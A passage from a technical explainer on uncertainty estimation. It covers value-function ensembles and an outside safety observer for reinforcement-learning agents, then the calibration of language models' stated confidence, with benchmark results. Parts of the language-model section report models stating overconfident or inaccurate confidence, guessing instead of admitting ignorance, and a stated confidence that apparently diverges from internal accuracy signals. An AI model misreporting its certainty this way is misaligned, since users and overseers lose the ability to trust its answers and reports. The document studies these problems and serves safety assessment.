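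The robot could learn these values by completing many deliveries and averaging the totals. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimates after every action instead. It moves each one towards a target that includes the agent's own estimate for the next state:

target = r + γ × Q(next state, next action)

This makes good use of each recorded step, but it also spreads errors to the estimates for earlier actions. If the estimate for the last action is 12 instead of 10, the estimates for the two earlier actions settle at 10.8 and 9.7, even though the robot recorded every reward correctly.

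A Q-value is an amount of reward, not a probability that the action is right or safe. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 100. Without discounting, a slow route with no collisions is worth 8, and a shortcut with a 1% risk of collision is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so the robot takes the shortcut. If the designers raise the penalty to 500, the shortcut is worth only 4.9 and the robot takes the slow route. The shortcut's collision risk is 1% in both cases, and nobody could work it out from either Q-value alone.

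A developer who needs a probability can train a separate Q-function with a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, without discounting. If a collision ends the run, the value is the probability of a collision under the agent's policy, and the developer can test the estimate with a Brier score.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning, a widely used form of temporal-difference learning, uses the highest value estimate among the next actions in its target. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate averages 0.56, and with ten such actions the highest averages 1.54. The highest estimate is therefore likely to be too high, even though each estimate is correct on average.

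The agent then learns from this inflated figure. If every state offers two such actions and the noise never fades, the average overestimate b satisfies b = 0.9 × (b + 0.56), which gives about 5.1. With ten actions it is about 13.9, although every reward in the example is 0. An agent that keeps acting can discover such errors by trying the overrated action, which is impossible for an agent that learns from a fixed set of records.

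Double Q-learning reduces the inflation by using one Q-function to choose the action and another to value it. If their errors are independent, the average estimate for the chosen action in this example is 0, the correct value. Clipped double Q-learning uses the smaller of two estimates, and SAC-N uses the smallest of N. If an agent has two Q-functions and picks the action with the highest minimum, its average estimate for that action is −0.10 when there are two actions to choose from and 0.68 when there are ten. Two Q-functions are therefore enough to prevent overestimation with two actions but not with ten, and a robot arm that can move continuously has infinitely many actions.

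Another pessimistic method subtracts a multiple of the spread from the average, which gives a lower confidence bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with the upper bound that agents commonly use to explore. Suppose three Q-functions value one action at 6, 7 and 8 and another at 2, 7 and 15.

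| Rule | First action | Second action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 8 | Second |
| Smallest estimate | 6 | 2 | First |
| Average minus two standard deviations | 5.4 | −2.7 | First |
| Average plus two standard deviations | 8.6 | 18.7 | Second |

The same disagreement can therefore make an agent avoid an action or seek it out. None of these rules corrects an error that all the functions share. If all three overestimate an action's value by 5, their minimum is also 5 too high.

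### Two kinds of spread

Disagreement between Q-functions about the average total reward is meant to measure ignorance, unlike random variation in the total reward itself, though people often confuse the two.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of possible totals, for example as a list of quantiles. A single distributional agent estimates only the randomness. To measure ignorance as well, designers can train a bootstrapped ensemble, whose members start from different random weights and learn from different random selections of the recorded steps. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, give the usual split for an ensemble of distributional agents, which they credit to Clements and colleagues:

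total variance = variance of the averaged quantiles (aleatoric) + average variance between members at each quantile (epistemic)

The table shows four ensembles of two members. The average prediction is 7 in every row.

| First member predicts | Second member predicts | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 14, equally likely | 0 or 14, equally likely | 49 | 0 |
| Always 0 | Always 14 | 0 | 49 |
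| 0 or 12, equally likely | 2 or 14, equally likely | 36 | 1 |
| Always 7 | Always 7 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the split gives zero uncertainty, even if the action's true value is zero. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add the squared distance between the ensemble's average and the learning target, which can reveal an error the ensemble members share on recorded steps. However, the target includes random rewards and the agent's own later estimates, and an untried action has no target.

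They use the result to decide which recorded steps the agent should learn from again. Agents commonly replay the steps with the largest prediction errors. In a test with five slot-machine levers that paid the same on average but with different amounts of noise, this rule kept selecting the noisiest lever. The new rule gives priority to steps where epistemic uncertainty is high relative to aleatoric uncertainty:

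priority = ½ log (1 + epistemic part ÷ aleatoric part)

It chose the less noisy levers more often and learned the average rewards more accurately. On 57 Atari games, an ensemble of ten agents also reached a higher median score with this rule than with the usual one. This is good evidence that the split helps training, but it does not support a separation claim, because even an inaccurate split could improve the choice of steps.

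### Adding a random function to each member

An ensemble's disagreement depends partly on its random starting weights. Randomized prior functions give designers more control over this disagreement. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. Suppose an action in a familiar state is worth 7, and the random networks of two members output 3 and −2 there. The trainable networks learn to output 4 and 9, so both members predict 7. In an unfamiliar state, the random networks might output −4 and 5. If the trainable networks still output 4 and 9, the members predict 0 and 14.

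An epistemic neural network generalises this idea. A random number, called the index, selects one of many possible functions, much like choosing a member of an ensemble. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, September 2026) examines how such networks fail in reinforcement learning, then develops DEVOTE, a method that uses uncertainty to help agents explore.

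Their first experiment was a regression task with no agent. They generated a random smooth curve for inputs between 0 and 10 and trained models on 150 points in three tight clusters. A good model should be uncertain in the gaps between clusters, but an ordinary ensemble of ten networks and an epistemic network with standard random priors both became confident there, even though their predictions were wrong. The random priors were almost straight lines over this range, and a straight line that is fixed at two clusters can't vary in the gap between them.

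Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced these priors with random sums of cosine waves, called randomized Fourier networks. The designer chooses a length scale ℓ, which sets how quickly the correlation between the function's values at two inputs falls as the inputs move apart. At distance d, the correlation is exp(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²). With a length scale of 1, it is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3, so uncertainty returns in the gaps between data points.

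They also tested the methods on eight real datasets, sorting each by one feature and holding out the middle third as unfamiliar. The AUROC measures how well uncertainty distinguishes familiar points from unfamiliar points where the prediction was badly wrong. The correlation is between uncertainty and the size of the error.

| Method | AUROC, real data | Correlation with error, real data | AUROC, random curves | Correlation with error, random curves |
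|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.734 | 0.30 | 0.931 | 0.41 |
| Standard random priors | 0.749 | 0.18 | 0.995 | 0.39 |
| Fourier priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.18 | 0.997 | 0.60 |
| Fourier priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.19 | 0.997 | 0.68 |

On real data, the epistemic networks were the best at detecting unfamiliar points but among the worst at ranking errors. One likely reason is that the researchers trained the networks' uncertainty part on the inputs alone, so it can detect unusual inputs but not outcomes that are hard to predict. The ordinary ensemble had an AUROC of 0.931 on the random curves despite its false confidence in the gaps, because AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, not their size.

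### Testing uncertainty about an agent's values

Random priors cause a further problem in temporal-difference learning. The target for one state contains the estimate for the next, so the random function appears in both. Moving it to one side shows what the trainable network actually learns from:

altered reward = r + γ × random function in next state − random function in current state

Suppose a step gives no reward, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and one member's random function outputs 3 in the current state and −2 in the next. That member learns as if the reward were 0.9 × (−2) − 3 = −4.8. If another member's function outputs −2 and then 5, it learns as if the reward were 6.5. These changes to the reward would cancel out over a sequence of steps if the network fitted them perfectly, but a network that fits them imperfectly passes the errors back to earlier states.

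Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore divide the learning among three networks. A base network learns values from the real rewards, and a corrector learns to cancel the random function in visited states. The third network computes the discounted sum of whatever the corrector fails to cancel in later states, so the estimates differ most for rarely visited states and for actions that lead to them.

To test this, the researchers froze a partly trained policy that swings a pole upright on a moving cart, and trained only the Q-functions for two million steps. They then examined 120 states, covering six configurations of the cart and pole at 20 rotation speeds each. They estimated each state's true value by running the frozen policy from it 16 times and averaging the total rewards. They counted the most frequently visited third of the states as familiar and the least visited third as unfamiliar. They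 left out the middle third, which makes detection easier than it would be in use.

With three networks, the new method detected unfamiliar states better than standard temporal-difference learning, and its uncertainty correlated more closely with the errors in its value estimates. The standard method slightly overestimated the values, and its uncertainty was nearly the same everywhere. In a second test, with a simulated running cheetah, the new method improved both measures only when the length scale was 2.5 or more. Even the improved Q-functions were badly wrong in some unfamiliar states, and the paper warns that the ensemble's spread is not a calibrated confidence interval.

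DEVOTE matched or beat all the other methods in three tests of how much of an environment an agent visits, and it earned the most reward in two harder control tasks. But its final version adds up the absolute sizes of the uncancelled remainders, because this helps the agent explore. The resulting signal scores the novelty the agent could reach and no longer estimates a standard deviation in units of reward. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also chose a length scale for each environment by measuring how well the agent explored, and the best value was 1 in a maze and 7.5 for the cheetah. A safety case would need to justify its length scale differently, such as with evidence about how quickly the consequences of an action change from one state to the next.

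DEVOTE must also reset some of its networks partway towards new random weights at regular intervals. Without these resets, the networks lost the ability to follow the changing signal, and an agent in a U-shaped maze stopped exploring with one corridor still unvisited. A weak novelty signal late in training may therefore mean that the networks have stopped adapting, not that the agent has seen everything.

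### Familiar states with unfamiliar futures

An agent can be in a familiar state and still be about to take an untried action. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) measure the resulting uncertainty without training an ensemble. They take a fixed random network and calculate artificial rewards for which that network is the exact value function. They then train a second network to recover that function from the rewards by temporal-difference learning. If the data cover everything the policy would do, the second network matches the first. If the policy would take actions outside the data, several value functions fit the data equally well, and the second network probably learns a different one. The squared difference between the two networks' outputs is the measure of uncertainty. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the average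 squared difference equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-functions.

The method was tested in a grid world where an agent has to open a door of a given colour. The records came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but always failed at some, such as opening doors in the north wall. The agent could reject the tasks with the most uncertain values before attempting them. The table gives the average reward.

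| How the agent chose which tasks to reject | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Novelty of the current state and action only | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Disagreement among 3 Q-functions | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Disagreement among 35 Q-functions | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| The new method | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Rejecting tasks by the novelty of the current state and action worked worse than rejecting them at random. Most combinations of grid and task were in the records, so novelty alone could not predict which ones the agent would fail. This favours Q-functions over detectors that only measure how unusual an image looks. But a method that reproduces the variance of an ensemble also misses the failures that the ensemble's variance misses.

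Such gaps are common when an agent learns only from fixed records. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that wears out. If a cautious operator always replaces it early, even 20 years of records would contain little about how a worn machine behaves.

SAC-N takes the smallest estimate for each action separately, which can be too pessimistic. Suppose one Q-function gives two actions values of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. A policy that chooses each action half the time has a value of 5 under both functions. But the minimum for each action is 0, so the policy's estimated value is also 0. Chenreddy and Delage instead find the worst case within a set of plausible combinations of action values, such as an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the estimates.

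Their method helped most when data were scarce. The scores below are for two simulated control tasks, where 100 is the return of a reference policy.

| Task and number of recorded steps | SAC-N | Ellipsoid from an ensemble | Ellipsoid from an epistemic network | Policies that produced the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft, 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 97 | 89 |
| Landing a spacecraft, 100,000 | 98 | 104 | 106 | 89 |
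| Balancing a pole, 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 77 | 90 |
| Balancing a pole, 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

With only 1,000 steps, every method balanced the pole worse than the policies that had produced the records. Pessimistic learning therefore does not guarantee that a new policy is at least as good as the old one. The experiments measured only reward, and a policy can earn more reward on average while causing more accidents, as the warehouse robot does when it takes the shortcut.

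### An outside observer in an assurance argument

*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) builds ensemble disagreement into a safety argument. The top claim is that the remaining risk of an agent colliding with obstacles is low enough. The argument lists possible causes of failure and measures against them. One measure is an observer outside the agent that watches for unfamiliar obstacles. The paper also lists ways the argument could fail, including an incomplete description of the environment, wrong assumptions about the sensors, and tests that miss rare cases.

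The observer counts how many agents in an ensemble would take each action and calculates the variance of the counts, so it doesn't need access to the Q-values. With ten agents and four possible actions, the variance is 18.75 if all ten choose the same action. If they split 3, 3, 2 and 2, it is only 0.25, which suggests that they are uncertain.

But agents can also disagree because two moves are equally good. If the goal lies diagonally ahead, five agents may go up and five may go right, which gives a variance of 6.25 without any ignorance. Eilers and colleagues correct for this by replacing the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one and recalculating the variance. If the variance is 6.25 with the familiar obstacle and 0.25 with the unfamiliar one, the difference of 6 indicates ignorance. If the variance is 6.25 both times, the observer raises no alarm.

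The agents trained on a 10-by-10 grid with ten known obstacles before an unknown one was added. The table gives averages over all possible positions of the agent and the unknown obstacle.

| Observer | Probability of a missed hazard | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | 0 |
| Disagreement alone | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement corrected for equally good moves | 0.25% | 11.2% |

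The corrected observer reduced missed hazards by a factor of about 17 compared with no observer, and by about 1.6 compared with disagreement alone. The paper's text gives factors of 20 and 1.75, which do not match its table. Eilers and colleagues suggest that a safety claim might require fewer than three missed hazards per 1,000, which only the corrected observer would meet.

That would be weak evidence for a bound claim. The researchers tuned several settings of the observer and report no separate test on new grids. They also assume that the agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm. Most seriously, the correction requires someone to identify the unfamiliar obstacle and replace it with a suitable familiar one. The researchers already knew which obstacle was unfamiliar, but a system that could identify it on its own would hardly need the observer. The paper leaves the choice of a suitable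 familiar scene to future work.

If each step of a 20-step journey had an independent 11.2% chance of a false alarm, about nine in ten journeys would include at least one. Eilers and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is high and that more realistic tests are needed before such results could support certification.

### An agent that changes its own inputs

The average in the grid experiment weights every position equally, but a working agent visits some positions far more often than others. Its policy determines which ones, so any measured error rate depends on the policy as well as on the environment.

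Suppose a robot in a building takes a well-known route on 99% of its journeys, where its value estimates are wrong by 0.1, and a rarely used route on 1%, where they are wrong by 5. The average error is about 0.15. If a policy update sends half the journeys along the rarely used route, the average error rises to 2.55, even though the building and the Q-function are the same. An update is quite likely to cause this kind of shift, because an agent prefers actions with high estimates and some estimates are high only by mistake.

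A developer who claims that a Q-function is calibrated therefore has to specify a frozen policy and a set of starting states. The developer can test the claim by running the policy many times from each state, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues did with the cart and pole. For example, the developer might claim that the true average reward lies within two standard deviations of the estimate in 95% of those states. If the agent keeps learning after release, the developer has to repeat the test whenever its policy changes.

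Claims about detection have the best support. The door experiment shows that disagreement between Q-functions can identify tasks an agent should refuse, including tasks that look familiar. But the tests covered only particular gaps in the records, such as doors in the north wall. A claim about a real robot would need tests on the kinds of gaps that robot will meet, and a measured rate of false alarms.

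Claims to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty are easier to check in a simulator than on medical images. If a developer runs the policy twice from the same simulator state, half the average squared difference between the two total rewards is an unbiased estimate of the true variance. The two runs are like independent opinions from two doctors, except that the developer can repeat them thousands of times. The developer can then compare the results with an ensemble's aleatoric estimate, which would show whether that estimate is right on average for the chosen states and policy. It may still be wrong for real streets, which may be more or less random than simulated ones.

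For bound claims, the smallest estimate in an ensemble is a weak lower confidence limit. Suppose ten Q-functions were independent draws from a correct posterior. The true value would be equally likely to hold any rank among the eleven numbers, so it would be below all ten estimates about 9% of the time. Reducing this to 0.1% would take 999 Q-functions. For the action the agent chooses, the true value would fall below the minimum more often, because the agent looks for actions with a high minimum. Counting collisions in independent simulated journeys with a frozen policy is simpler and needs no Q-function, but the resulting limit applies to the real robot only as far as the simulator matches reality.

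### Harms that the reward leaves out

Even a perfect Q-function predicts only what the designers chose to reward. In one of the DEVOTE experiments, a simulated robot arm has to carry a cube to a target. It gains reward for lifting the cube and a large bonus for reaching the target. It loses reward for letting go and for large movements, but not for hitting a person. With enough experience, every Q-function in an ensemble could learn the exact value of a movement that injures somebody, so their disagreement about it would be zero.

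Discounting can nearly remove a distant harm from a value estimate, even when the reward includes that harm. The cart-and-pole test used a γ of 0.99 to calculate the true values. At that setting, an accident 1,000 steps in the future counts for about 0.004% as much as an immediate one. Designers can raise γ, but learning then depends on longer chains of estimates, in which errors can build up.

The safety case therefore needs a separate part for the rewards. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, propose a high-level argument on which developers could base a safety case for reinforcement-learning agents. They stress the choice of rewards and costs because it critically affects safety, and they consider social as well as technical factors. In their view, a system that nobody can show to be safe may never become acceptable in safety-critical uses,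 whatever its benefits. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, likewise require that learning be demonstrably safe as well as effective. They add that reinforcement learning is particularly suitable where engineers have no explicit model of how a system and its environment interact. In those settings, engineers will also find it hardest to list every harm that the reward should penalise.

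## Language models asked how sure they are

A user can ask a language model how sure it is, whereas a designer who wants to know how uncertain a value function is has to train several and compare their estimates. Asking requires no access to the model's internals, but the reply is generated text like the rest of the output, and it can differ from the confidence implied by the model's token probabilities or its repeated answers.

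### Token probabilities, repeated answers and verbalized confidence

To get confidence in a whole answer, an analyst has to combine the probabilities of its tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that the result depends on the method. Suppose a model writes "Port Moresby" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 0.72. Their geometric mean, which avoids penalising long answers, is 0.85, and the first token alone gives 0.90.

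Token probabilities become less informative when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends by naming option C, the next token is almost certain to be C, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), where they had planned to compare token probabilities with verbalized confidence. Many companies also restrict access to token probabilities.

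Repeated sampling needs only the text of several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy groups these answers by meaning, usually with the help of a second language model that checks whether two answers imply each other. It then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(meaning) × log₂ p(meaning)

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia. It answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 1.16 bits. Semantic entropy would be zero if all ten answers meant Canberra, but also if all ten were "Sydney", so it misses an error that the model makes every time, just as a deep ensemble misses an error that all its members share.

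Verbalized confidence requires only a few extra words of output. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) object in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it. They are promoting a rival type of model, and their objection needs to be tested by measurement.

### Early results and training on human feedback

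In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. That year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models whether their own proposed answers were true, and took the probability of the token "True" as a measure of confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that models can express calibrated confidence when asked in a suitable way.

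Later results were less encouraging. According to the same review, Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that verbalized confidence was often too high, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback distorts a model's internal probabilities. In this training, people compare answers, and the developer rewards the model for giving the kind they prefer. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer a confident tone, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

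Figures in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) are consistent with this. Before any tuning, the average stated confidence of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, was between 19% and 67%, depending on the experiment. It was about 88% for the versions their developers tuned to follow instructions.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, tests verbalized confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The lead author wrote them all by hand, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

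- Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble ends up after somebody puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
- Mathematics questions require several exact steps, so one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer.
- Word-lookup questions ask for details such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- "Unknowable" questions ask for facts that only a witness could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

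Each model had to give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 that the answer was right. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess. Each model answered every question three times.

The researchers use the Brier score, which reflects accuracy and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as well as calibration. Five of the 15 models did worse than somebody who guesses at random and always states 25%, who would average 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. This does not necessarily mean those models were poorly calibrated, because a model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% would score 0.22, also worse than the random guesser. A fairer comparison is the score each model would get by always stating its own accuracy, which the fourth column of the table gives.

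| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
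| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Only the last five models in the table did worse than the random guesser. For two of them, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, verbalized confidence was still better than stating the same number every time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would clearly have done better with a constant. Flash-Lite nearly always gave a figure either close to 25% or above 80%, and its answers were hardly more likely to be right when it gave the higher figure.

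The two best models have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer mistakes, while Claude Opus 4.6 was better at indicating which of its answers were mistakes. A developer who wants to pass doubtful answers to a person might therefore prefer Claude Opus 4.6.

The human tester was one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that two models scored better than this person, but the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. The tester had the lowest ECE.

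On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated about 25% confidence but were right much more often than that. If nobody could know the answers and all the options were equally plausible, guesses would be right about 25% of the time, and the human tester's were right 28% of the time. The options therefore probably contained clues, since some kiosk colours are more common than others. The models seem to have used these clues to choose an answer without raising their confidence in it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider such underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses. But in a system that passes doubtful answers to a person, that person would have to check more correct answers.

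### Confidence that responds too little to difficulty

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before testing 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading comprehension.

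The researchers designed a test called LifeEval to vary the difficulty without changing the type of question. They tell a model a person's sex and an age the person reached, and ask it to guess the age at death. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers can check the model's confidence in each answer against a known value, which most tests don't allow.

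For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For guesses that had to be within 20 years, it averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and find it in people too. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does.

The averages hide large differences between models. The last column of the next table shows how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. It would be 0 for a model that fully adjusts its confidence for difficulty and about 1 for one whose confidence stays the same.

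| Model | Average confidence | Actual probability | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 |

Claude Haiku 3 expressed much the same confidence whether its answer had to be correct to within one year or 20 years. The bottom three models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The correlation between verbalized confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 for the study's five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. These results count against Vandeventer and colleagues' objection, at least for questions of this kind, because generated text can evidently contain accurate probabilities.

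However, LifeEval is an unusually favourable test. The models may have seen the life tables in training, and the difficulty of each question is apparent from the question itself, whereas an obscure factual question contains no sign that a model's memory is wrong. The results for the other question sets also depend on which answers the researchers kept. They left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", and they kept only questions that every model had answered in a readable form. This reduced the 230 logic questions to 86.

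### How often current models guess

Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026. For these, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a related measurement, the share of questions on which a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as:

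wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rates range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, so a user also needs to see how many of the answers it does give are wrong. The firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which lets us calculate the missing figures. The numbers below are approximate.

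| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses slightly more readily than Claude Opus 5.5, but its answers are wrong less often because it can answer more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon's answers are the most reliable, but it answers fewer than half the questions correctly. A low rate can also mean that a model can answer few questions and declines the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

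These figures can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The effort setting also affects the rate, which for Gemini 4 Carbon is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI revised some of its own published results for GPT-6 Astra after the launch. A safety case that cites such a figure has to state the model version, the effort setting, the test version and the date.

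### Where the stated number comes from

A model may contain better information about its accuracy than it reports. Miao and Ungar looked for such information in the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, of three small open models. They had the models answer each question 50 times and recorded how often the answer was right. They then looked for a weighted sum of the activations, called a direction, that rises with this success rate.

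In Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction from one direction had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second direction predicted the confidence that the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were unrelated, was below 0.04 in every layer of the network.

To test whether the second kind of direction affects what the model writes, Miao and Ungar added it to the activations or subtracted it. On mathematics problems, this moved Llama's average verbalized confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. The questions were the same, so stated confidence can change greatly without any change in the difficulty of the task.

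When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the two directions were partly opposed.

The evidence does not fully support Miao and Ungar's conclusion that models have an internal signal of when they are likely to be wrong but don't report it accurately. Two unrelated directions can give readings that rise and fall together, just as height and arm length are separate measurements but tall people tend to have long arms. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion weights, and the detailed comparison of directions used a version of Qwen without instruction tuning. In the LifeEval study, reasoning models solved the problem and stated their confidence in the same reply,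 and most were well calibrated in that setting. Whether large models have a signal they fail to report is an open question, and developers who hope to improve verbalized confidence through training are assuming that a useful internal signal exists.

Other experiments suggest that a model's stated confidence depends partly on who gave the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* cites research showing that chat models are more confident in their own answers than in the same answers from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by inserting each of the four options once as the model's own reply and once in the user's message, then asking for the model's confidence as a percentage. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) draws a similar conclusion. If a given system shows this effect, presenting its answer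 as somebody else's in a second conversation might produce a lower figure.

### How wording and language change the number

Models tend to give round numbers when asked for their confidence. In Michael and colleagues' study, 91% of the confidence figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found the same clustering in GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on a scale from 0 to 100. It also found that the distribution changed on coarser scales and on unusual ones, such as a scale from 60 to 100 where 60 means no confidence. Clustering limits how finely a developer can adjust the confidence threshold below which answers are flagged. If most of a model's answers are at 85%, 90% or 95%, raising the threshold from 86% to 90% would flag few or no extra answers, but raising it from 90% to 91% may flag another third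 of them.

Small changes in wording seem to matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 in two equivalent ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that verbalized confidence was very stable when the researchers reworded the request for an answer (a robustness score of 0.986) and somewhat less so when they reworded the request for confidence (0.913). Smaller models were less stable.

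If a model's confidence figures under two prompts are highly correlated, a detection claim tested with one prompt is likely to hold for the other, but a calibration claim may not. If the new prompt raised every figure by 15 points, the correlation would be perfect and the ranking of the answers would stay the same, but a model that had been calibrated would now be 15 points overconfident.

Changing the language of the questions can harm calibration more. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages. In English, verbalized confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, the ECE was 0.429 for token probabilities and 0.561 for verbalized confidence, which means that stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average. Verbalized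 confidence was worse than token probabilities at ranking answers in English and in the African languages. By contrast, Michael and colleagues found verbalized confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, although written reasoning had distorted the token probabilities in their test.

### Ambiguous questions

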